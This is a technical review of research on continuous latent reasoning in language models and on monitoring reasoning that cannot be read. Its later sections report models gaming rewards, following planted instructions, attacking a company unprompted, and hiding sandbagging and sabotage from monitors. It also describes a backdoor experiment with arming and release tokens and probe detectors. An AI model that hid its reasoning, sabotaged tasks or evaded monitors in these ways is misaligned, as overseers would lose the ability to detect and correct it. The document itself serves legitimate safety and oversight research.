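The researchers trained separate models for ProsQA and arithmetic, starting from GPT-2 Small, and repeated the work with Llama-3.2-1B. Besides Coconut and CODI, they trained two controls that each change one part of Coconut. The pause-token control, which Hao and colleagues also used, keeps the training schedule but has no feedback. A "disturbed" Coconut keeps the feedback but uses a stage other than the scheduled one in 30% of its training steps. Two further models, GPT-2 without fine-tuning and GPT-2 fine-tuned on written reasoning, never learned to use thoughts.

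Aswal and colleagues looked for evidence of search by repeating a probe from Hao and colleagues that makes a model output a category after a set number of thoughts. In the table, a spread of 1 means the possible next categories are equally likely, and 0 means one of them has all the probability. The last three columns show how often the most probable category was on a route to the right answer.

| Thoughts | Spread, Coconut | Spread, pause tokens | Leader right, Coconut, % | Leader right, pause tokens, % | Leader right, disturbed Coconut, % |
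|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 90.7 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 63.2 | 71.6 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 70.9 |

Coconut seems to explore several branches and then settle on a good one. The pause-token control shows the same pattern slightly more clearly, even though it has no feedback. The disturbed Coconut has feedback but gets worse with depth. Feedback is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the pattern, and the training schedule explains it better.

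The spread in the first row is less informative than it seems, because after one thought Coconut and the pause-token control give all the candidates together a probability that rounds to zero. The spread describes only how that negligible probability is divided. Cui and colleagues found that a standard Coconut model given too few thoughts often outputs the answer directly, which may be what happens here. The disturbed Coconut, which continues to be trained on the early stages, gives the candidates a combined probability of 97%.

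A model can rank the candidates well without training on the task. Before any continuous thoughts, GPT-2 without fine-tuning ranked a correct category first in 81.3% of problems, although it gave the candidates combined only 7% of its probability. It may have picked up the regularities that Cheng and Zhang found in ProsQA's graphs.

### Decodable arithmetic without feedback

For arithmetic, the researchers projected the six thoughts and the vector that comes out after the last one onto the vocabulary. They counted how often the decoded tokens included an intermediate result from the reference solution.

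| Vector | CODI, % | Coconut, % | Pause tokens, % | Written reasoning only, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.1 | 29.4 | 65.4 | 51.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 65.6 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 64.3 | 40.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 70.8 | 30.4 | 60.0 | 39.4 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 64.8 | 58.9 | 12.1 |
| 7 | 70.1 | 29.2 | 58.6 | 36.2 |
| Average | 41.5 | 45.4 | 62.1 | 28.2 |
| Problems solved | 41.8 | 35.7 | 26.4 | 41.9 |

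The pause-token control shows readable intermediate results most often but solves the fewest problems, so such results are a poor guide to how well a model calculates. The vectors also often fail to match the solution's steps in order. CODI's first vector matches the first step in 63.9% of problems, but its third matches the third step in only 15.3%.

Aswal and colleagues point out that the alternation between readable and unreadable vectors cannot come from CODI's training objective, because Coconut and the model that only learned written reasoning also alternate. The pause-token control doesn't alternate, and its rate declines gradually from 65% to 59%. In GPT-2, the alternation may therefore come from feeding vectors back, as the two-pass account of CODI suggests.

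In Llama, the strict alternation disappears, and CODI's readable vectors are the first, fourth and seventh. CODI's average of 30.2% is no higher than the 30.7% for Llama without fine-tuning, which solves only 7.7% of the problems. The disturbed Coconut solves 51.7%, more than any other Llama model with thoughts, but shows intermediate results in only 9.0% of cases.

The decoded numbers could still be meaningful, since the control may use the results at the pause tokens to work out its answer. The comparison only undermines the inference that a readable number shows the calculation depends on feedback or on a particular training method.

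### Accuracy with and without thoughts

The table shows what happened when the researchers removed the thoughts from trained models, or the pause tokens from the control.

| Accuracy in % | ProsQA, GPT-2, with | Without | Arithmetic, GPT-2, with | Without | Arithmetic, Llama, with | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
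| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Disturbed Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 | 51.7 | 49.4 |

As in other studies, Coconut and CODI need their thoughts for arithmetic but not for ProsQA. (A second table in the paper gives CODI 24.8% without thoughts instead of 25.6%, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

Removal can be a misleading test, as the Llama pause-token control shows. Its pause tokens are the same for every problem, so as inputs they carry no information about the problem, but removing them lowers accuracy to 3.9%. A Llama model trained to answer directly solves about 30%, so part of the drop must come from giving the control an input format it never trained on. The same may be true of the drops for Coconut and CODI.

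The disturbed Coconut on GPT-2 improves by more than eight points when its thoughts are removed, probably because its mixed schedule kept including stage 0, in which the model writes out the whole solution. Without thoughts, it may return to written reasoning, which would explain why its 39.1% is so close to the 41.9% of the model trained only on written reasoning. If so, the improvement is weak evidence about whether the thoughts did anything when they were present.

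### Patching thoughts into another problem

Because a model may have a backup route to the answer, removing its thoughts doesn't show how much they influence the answer when they are present. Aswal and colleagues measured this influence with activation patching, which compares three runs:

1. The clean run answers one problem, such as the team problem, whose answer is 24.
2. The corrupted run answers an unrelated problem with a different answer, say 15.
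3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but the researchers overwrite the hidden state at one position and layer with the one from the clean run.

They then measure how far the predictions in the second and third runs are from those in the clean run. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where *P* is the clean distribution over tokens and *Q* the one compared with it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

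The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as *Q* gives less probability to the tokens that *P* favours. After averaging it over the tokens of the answer, the researchers calculate a recovery score:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean predictions, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse. The following example uses invented numbers and groups all other answers into one.

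| Run | 24 | 15 | Other | Divergence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0 | |
| Corrupted | 2% | 90% | 8% | 3.26 | |
| Weaker patch | 20% | 70% | 10% | 1.19 | 0.64 |
| Stronger patch | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.24 | 0.93 |

With the weaker patch, the model would still answer 15, yet the score is 0.64 because the divergence depends heavily on how close to zero the probability of 24 has fallen. A high score means that the patch moved the predictions a long way towards the clean answer, but it may not have changed the model's answer.

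The next table gives recovery scores calculated from the paper's average divergences. In each case the researchers patched either every position in the question or all the thoughts together.

| Model and task | Question patched | Thoughts patched |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2, ProsQA | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Coconut, GPT-2, arithmetic | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Disturbed Coconut, GPT-2, arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.64 |
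| CODI, GPT-2, arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Pause tokens, GPT-2, arithmetic | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Coconut, Llama, arithmetic | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| CODI, Llama, arithmetic | 0.55 | 0.29 |

In GPT-2 Coconut, the thoughts can largely override an unrelated arithmetic question. Patching them restores more of the clean answer than patching the whole question does. The paper reports the same for CODI, but by CODI's average divergences, patching the question restores more. In Llama, the thoughts have much less effect, which is consistent with Hao and colleagues' observation that Coconut helps larger models less.

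These scores show that the thoughts carry information about the answer, but they don't identify which information. Patching all the thoughts copies any intermediate results they contain, and possibly the final answer too. A model could therefore score high by taking the answer from its last thoughts, without using any of the intermediate steps that researchers decode.

On ProsQA, the model follows the question almost entirely. This fits the removal results but doesn't rule out a search, because the unrelated problem has different options. For example, Zhu and colleagues' hand-built model depends completely on its thoughts and picks whichever option appears in the last one. If it were given clean thoughts with another problem's options, the clean answer would only tie with the other nodes in the thought. A fairer test would pair problems that have the same names and options but different answers,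 as Cheng and Zhang did by swapping the destinations of two arrows.

### Directions that matter to the answer

A thought's influence might also be too small for these tests to detect. Aswal and colleagues therefore looked for the directions in which changing a thought most affects the loss. For every problem, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the thought raises the loss fastest. They then stacked the gradients into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared length.

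A small number of directions was enough. Of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2, Coconut needed about 12 on ProsQA and 127 on arithmetic, and CODI needed about 33 and 36. If the columns of *B* are these directions, $BB^\top h$ is the part of thought *h* that lies along them, and the researchers rescaled this part by a factor α:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\, B B^\top h$$

For example, if a thought is the vector (3, 4) and its only sensitive direction is the first coordinate, multiplying that coordinate by α gives (0, 4) when α = 0 and (6, 4) when α = 2. The control experiment scaled an equal number of random directions instead. The table shows arithmetic accuracy at α = 0, which deletes the sensitive part of the thought and keeps the rest.

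| Accuracy in % | Unedited | Sensitive part deleted | Random part deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 35.7 | 9.2 | 34.6 |
| Disturbed Coconut, GPT-2 | 30.8 | 9.9 | 28.9 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| Coconut, Llama | 33.2 | 31.3 | 33.4 |
| CODI, Llama | 44.4 | 11.3 | 44.6 |

The disturbed Coconut shows most clearly that a model's answer can depend on what its thoughts contain even when the model doesn't need them. It solves 39.1% of the problems with no thoughts, 30.8% with its own thoughts, and 9.9% with the sensitive part of those thoughts removed.

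Llama Coconut shows nearly the opposite pattern. Removing its thoughts lowers its score by 21 points, but deleting their sensitive part lowers it by only two. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that using averaged thoughts did little harm to a similar model. Performance seems to depend more on having something in those positions than on the content of particular thoughts.

On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive part of the thought left GPT-2 Coconut's accuracy at 98.0%. Multiplying that part by 10 changed only 0.2% of the answers, but multiplying it by 100 changed 34.4%, compared with 1.2% for random directions. The sensitive part makes up only 2.6% of the thought's length, so multiplying it by 100 adds a vector about 2.6 times as long as the thought. The random edit adds one about 12 times as long but changes far fewer answers, which is good evidence that edits along the sensitive directions affect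 the answer more than edits along random ones.

A much smaller edit was enough to change Llama Coconut's answers. A factor of five, which changes the thought by roughly a tenth of its length, altered half of its ProsQA answers. Some of those answers may not have switched to the other option, because the edit may have made the model write something else. CODI's answers hardly changed on either base model, whatever the factor.

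Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use their thoughts to varying degrees, so the categories "used" and "bypassed" are too crude. The arithmetic results support this well, but the ProsQA evidence mostly concerns what a thought could do under a strong enough intervention. In ordinary runs, GPT-2 Coconut's thoughts had only small components along the directions that could have changed its answers, and removing those components made no difference.

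### Edits aimed at the answer

Chang and colleagues make stronger claims about models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They call early thoughts "causal hubs" with disproportionate control over the answer, and they describe a sequence of thoughts as a plan that can transfer from one problem to another. They base these claims on three kinds of intervention.

| Intervention | Answers changed, % | Change in the target answer's log-probability |
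|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7 | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7 | −0.12 |
| Turn an early thought towards an anchor vector | 21.5 | +0.85 |
| Move an early thought along the gradient | 24.1 | +1.02 |
| Insert another problem's thoughts | 2.5 | −0.05 |
| Insert another problem's written reasoning | 95.0 | −4.51 |

Removing all the thoughts leaves 89.3% of the answers unchanged, so together they have only a modest effect on the answers. Keeping only the first thought lowers the share of changed answers by just two percentage points, less than one would expect if that thought were a hub. Cutting the sequence short also can't separate the effects of early and late thoughts, because it always removes the late ones first. A direct comparison would remove only the second thought in one test and only the fifth in another.

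The patching results for GPT-2 Coconut are better evidence that early thoughts matter. On arithmetic, restoring only the second thought gives a recovery score of 0.40, while restoring only the sixth gives 0.07. Patching somewhat favors early thoughts, because they can act through all later thoughts. In Llama Coconut, no single thought scores above about 0.13.

The targeted edits have larger effects, but Chang and colleagues build them from information about the answer. The gradient edit moves the second thought in the direction that most raises the likelihood of the correct answer. The other edit turns that thought towards the last thought the model produced on the most similar training problem.

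Such an edit proves that changing the thought can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses the thought to produce the answer. Almost any input to a neural network, probably even a comma in the question, can be shifted in some direction that makes a chosen output more likely. For example, in GPT-2 Coconut on ProsQA, amplifying the right directions changed a third of the answers, although deleting them changed nothing. Amplification by a factor of 100 also changed 49.4% of the pause-token control's answers.

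The edits would be more informative if they were compared with a random edit of the same size, which Chang and colleagues don't report, and with the same gradient step applied to an unimportant word in the question. If editing the thought had a much larger effect than editing the word, that would suggest the thought has a special role.

The researchers also report that their edits raise accuracy on GSM8K. The gradient edit's largest gain was 1.8 points, from 50.4% to 52.2%, for Coconut on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the edit changed about 24% of the answers there too, it did not control them precisely, because either nearly as many became wrong as became right, or most of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

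The transplants come closest of the three to testing normal use, because the inserted thoughts come from the model's own runs. They changed only 2.5% of the answers, fewer than removing the thoughts did. If thoughts held a plan for solving the problem, inserting a plan for a different problem should do more harm than removing the plan. The result looks more like Kshirsagar's chess model, in which almost any vector of the right size would work.

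Chang and colleagues still interpret the results as a transfer of plans, because 48.3% of the transplants were "directional", meaning they moved the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If the percentage refers to all transplants, about half would move that way by chance. If it refers only to those that changed the answer, the thoughts carried over the other problem's answer in about 1.2% of problems and the written reasoning in 28.5%. Thoughts don't transfer a plan better than text does on either reading.

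### Influence from one thought to the next

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* overwrites one thought at a time with zeros and lets the model compute the rest. It covers Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama and a four-billion-parameter Qwen. In several models, the edit changed 10% to 20% of arithmetic answers or more. It mostly changed fewer than 10% of commonsense answers. The effect depended on the step, and in several models it peaked in the middle of the sequence rather than at the start.

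The researchers acknowledge that zeros are unlike anything a model processes in training. For one CODI model, they compared zeros with five other replacements, including averages and random noise, and the same steps stood out each time. This makes the comparison between steps more reliable than the absolute percentages.

One experiment traced influence between steps by overwriting thought *t* and measuring how much this changed the model's predictions for the correct answer when it had to answer after a later thought *s*. In written reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence went from one step to the next. Continuous thoughts more often affected distant steps directly, and in Coconut the strongest link frequently ran from an early thought to the last one.

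Attention makes such jumps possible, since the last thought can attend directly to the first. The jumps are hard to reconcile with a strict chain in which each thought passes its result only to the next. But the measure may exaggerate them. It records changes in the predicted final answer, which may be largest at late steps because the model has worked out the answer by then. Changing an intermediate result at the second thought could have little effect on the answer predicted at that step.

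The same paper finds that a model's predictions can favor one answer while its thoughts still seem to encode both. For yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different attempts, the researchers scored each step by the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so 70% "yes" and 30% "no" gives 0.3. The model's own predictions scored low from the start, while a separate probe of the thoughts gave higher scores until the last step. The paper interprets this as a sign that the losing answer remains available in the thoughts. However, a probe that couldn't detect either answer would assign 50% to each and get the highest possible score, so the gap may partly reflect the probe's failure to read the thoughts.

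Duraipandian and colleagues look at the path of the thoughts as a whole, without intervening on individual thoughts. For each pair of consecutive steps, they take the natural logarithm of the second step's length divided by the first's. A step of length 10 after one of length 5 gives 0.69, and a positive value means the path is expanding. In GPT-2 CODI the steps tended to shrink or keep their length, while in Coconut they lengthened sharply in the middle of the sequence. Adding SIM-CoT's supervision removed this expansion.

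They suggest that expansion may mean the model is exploring several lines of reasoning, and that contraction may mean it is settling on one, but say that causal tests are needed to confirm this. The length of a step doesn't show how many candidates a thought holds. A thought could also move a long way because it switches from storing a number to some other role.

Aswal and colleagues compared how much the thoughts change between steps with their causal influence. In GPT-2 models whose thoughts had little influence, the thoughts barely changed after the first one, and the sensitive directions stayed nearly the same from step to step. Both changed more where influence was stronger. This relationship did not hold in Llama, where Coconut's arithmetic thoughts hardly changed and CODI's ProsQA thoughts kept changing even though the model doesn't need them.

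## Detecting unwanted reasoning in thoughts that cannot be read

Written reasoning has repeatedly exposed misbehaviour to people who oversee AI systems, but continuous thoughts leave no text for them to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes models that exploited flaws in their training reward, manipulated data or followed instructions planted on a website. These models often stated their plans in their chains of thought, in phrases such as "Let's hack". In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites a policy researcher who called reading the chains of thought one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

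### The case for keeping reasoning in writing

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why written reasoning can reveal a model's plans. The first is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, though they could learn to stop. The second is that hard tasks require it. Information in an ordinary transformer moves up through the layers and can get from a late layer back to an early one only as a written token, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through text.

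A model that reasons in continuous thoughts does not have to write its intermediate steps as text, because each thought carries the output of the last layer straight back to the first. Korbak and colleagues name Coconut as a threat to monitoring for this reason.

The size of the threat depends on how much a model can compute between written tokens. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* refines a measure from Google DeepMind, which counts the longest chain of basic operations that never passes through text. For an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, hidden states of *d* numbers and a context of *n* tokens, it is roughly

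$$D = L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\big)$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a model with continuous thoughts, one multiplies *D* by the number of thoughts.

GPT-2 Small has a serial depth of about 800, so six thoughts bring it to about 4,800. This is well below the upper limit of 17,000 that Redwood Research gives for open models that reason in words. Most of the models in experiments on continuous thoughts therefore do less unwritten serial computation than the deepest ordinary models can do before writing a token. The concern is about larger models that use many more thoughts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama with a context of 8,192 tokens has a serial depth of about 2,500, so 1,000 thoughts would bring it to about 2.5 million.

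The arithmetic results of Chang and colleagues and of Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that continuous thoughts are more readable than this argument assumes. But the models they studied had learned from written equations, and finding a 30 and a 40 in a list of tokens is much easier than recognising a plan to deceive someone, which may not contain any single word that reveals it.

Written reasoning is also an imperfect standard. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which replacing a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task. In another, strings of dots worked as well as a readable chain of thought, much as pause tokens do on ProsQA. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete and recommend monitoring them only alongside other safety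 methods. Their case for monitoring requires only that the text sometimes reveals misbehaviour that a model's actions don't.

### What developers said in 2026

In its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends that, all else equal, architectures should need written reasoning for long serial calculations until interpretability methods offer similar insight. In January, the Forum judged that these methods did not yet do so.

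In September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model repeats some of its layers, as Huginn and Ouro do. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. A forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post explains that such looping happens within one token and passes no additional hidden state to the next, so it is a smaller change than Coconut's. It also quotes a researcher who worries that OpenAI could easily add more loops later. None of these documents describes a deployed model that uses continuous thoughts.

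OpenAI reports that its models are becoming harder to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes sabotage. OpenAI calls preserving chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal, but adds that it needs other ways to audit its models.

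In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three causes for the decline. Models increasingly mix reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, they are better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. None of these causes involves continuous thoughts, but architecture may still contribute. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without a chain of thought.

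Outsiders have little information to judge such changes. An audit in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that none of the three companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four indicators the paper recommends, which cover the quality of the reasoning text and how well monitors work. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the serial depth of their models, including advanced internal prototypes, and to publish a policy on latent reasoning.

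### A model with a hidden trigger

If continuous thoughts come into use, overseers may have to detect bad reasoning without reading it. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested this kind of detection on a GPT-2 Coconut model. Ramjee trained the model with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains special tokens, to know which thoughts should count as bad.

The training data came from 12,000 short social scenarios. In one, a friend has lent Jack $10,000 to start a business, and Jack has not paid it back. In the moral version, Jack gives the friend $12,000. In the immoral version, he says he repaid the loan by donating the money to charity. GPT-4o wrote five steps of reasoning for each version, and Coconut's schedule then replaced each step with two continuous thoughts.

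An "arming" token at the start of the prompt came with immoral reasoning, and a "release" token allowed the immoral action only if the arming token was also present. The last column shows the model's behavior on 1,000 new scenarios, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Tokens in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Share of training, % | Moral actions in the test, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
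| None | moral | moral | 40 | 94.2 |
| Arming only | immoral | moral | 20 | 91.7 |
| Release only | moral | moral | 20 | 93.8 |
| Both | immoral | immoral | 20 | 12.4 |

In the last stage of training, the first two rows no longer differ in their text, because all the written reasoning has been removed and both end in the moral action. Any immoral content in the armed model's thoughts must come from earlier stages, where some immoral steps were still written out. Ramjee continued to use these stages for 30% of the later training examples.

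Ramjee concludes that the armed model reasons immorally while acting morally. The behaviour alone doesn't establish this, since the model can attend to both tokens when it chooses an action. Its choice could depend only on whether both tokens are present and not on its thoughts, as seems to happen with fine-tuned models on ProsQA. More thoughts did strengthen the effect. With both tokens, moral actions fell from 43.7% with two thoughts to 12.4% with six, the number used in the main tests. But pause tokens in place of the extra thoughts might have had the same effect. A better test would be to copy the armed model's thoughts into a run with only the release token and see whether the immoral action follows.

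### The detector and its accuracy

Ramjee's detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a thought and converts it into a probability. Each of the six thoughts has its own probe:

$$p(\text{armed} \mid z_k) = \sigma(w_k \cdot z_k + b_k)$$

Here $w_k$ holds 768 learned weights, $b_k$ is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probes learned to distinguish runs with both tokens from runs with only the release token, and the model's actions differ between these two kinds of run. Ramjee then tested the probes on runs with only the arming token and runs with neither token, and nearly all the actions in both are moral. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

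| Thought | Accuracy on the training pair, % | Accuracy on the test pair, % | Armed runs caught, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 89.4 | 887 | 94 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 84.7 | 839 | 92 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 78.3 | 774 | 91 |
| 4 | 93.4 | 71.2 | 702 | 90 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 64.8 | 631 | 86 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 58.3 | 563 | 83 |

The paper's figures for later thoughts are inconsistent. The counts in the last row imply an accuracy of 74.0%, but the paper reports 58.3%. The reported accuracies and those implied by the counts agree closely on the first thought, and both decline after it. A probe on the average of all six thoughts scored 68.7%, so averaging weakens the signal.

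Ramjee interprets the decline as "plan then suppress", in which the model starts with an immoral plan and then moves towards a moral action. The geometry fits this interpretation, since the armed model's first thought is slightly closer to the first thought of the model with both tokens, while its last thought is closer to the last thought of the model with neither. Ramjee therefore recommends monitoring the earliest thoughts.

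A simpler explanation is that the probe detects the arming token. Ramjee kept the probe from relying on the release token by including it in both halves of the training pair. But the arming token distinguishes the bad runs in both the training pair and the test pair, so a probe that only recognised that token's trace would transfer just as well. The trace could also be strongest in the first thought and fade later. To separate the two explanations, one could train a model with two different arming tokens, fit the probe on runs with one, and test it on runs with the other.

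The model acts differently in the test pair than in the training pair, but both pairs use the same model, kind of scenario and arming token. Ramjee notes that the results may not extend to larger models, other latent reasoning methods or misbehaviour that arises without a backdoor.

### What the error rate would mean in use

Even at its best, the detector would raise mostly false alarms if bad reasoning were rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 runs contains it. Applying the first probe's error rates to 100,000 runs gives these results:

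| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs with bad reasoning | 89 | 11 |
| 99,900 harmless runs | 9,391 | 90,509 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.4% to about 0.09% without any loss in detection. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also reduce the share of bad runs detected.

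The probe could still serve as a first filter, since it leaves about a tenth of the runs to check and finds most of the bad ones. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when the model can easily try again. But alerts are harder to check with continuous thoughts than with a written chain of thought, which a reviewer can read to see what caused the alert. With a probe, the reviewer has only a probability, the question and the model's action, and the armed model's actions look harmless.

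### Classifying a thought and explaining it

A probe detects only the property its designer chose in advance. In Jack's case, it might flag the thought as armed but would not reveal the lie about the charity. Training a probe also requires labelled examples. Ramjee could label every run by its tokens, but misbehaviour that nobody planted has no such labels, and a probe trained on lies between friends might miss sabotage in a computer program.

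Explaining a latent thought would require putting its content into words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text for a monitor. Decoders such as SIM-CoT's do this for arithmetic, but they learn from reference solutions, which don't exist for reasoning that a model conceals.

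Natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, describe a model's hidden states in words without needing reference descriptions. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an attempt to apply them to continuous thoughts. Redwood Research does not count an autoencoder's output as readable text if training has strongly optimised it to carry information about hidden states. Such training could turn ordinary words into a code in which they no longer have their usual meanings.

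Measures of written reasoning would not show whether such descriptions are accurate. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A fluent description could score well on both even if the model writing it had worked out the reasoning itself rather than reading it from the vectors.

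Ramjee's scenarios would allow a more direct check, because each comes with the immoral reasoning used in training. A researcher could give the describing model the armed thoughts from Jack's scenario but not the prompt. If the model's description mentioned a false claim about charity, the model would have recovered something specific to the scenario. A description that mentioned only dishonesty would add little to the probe's alert.
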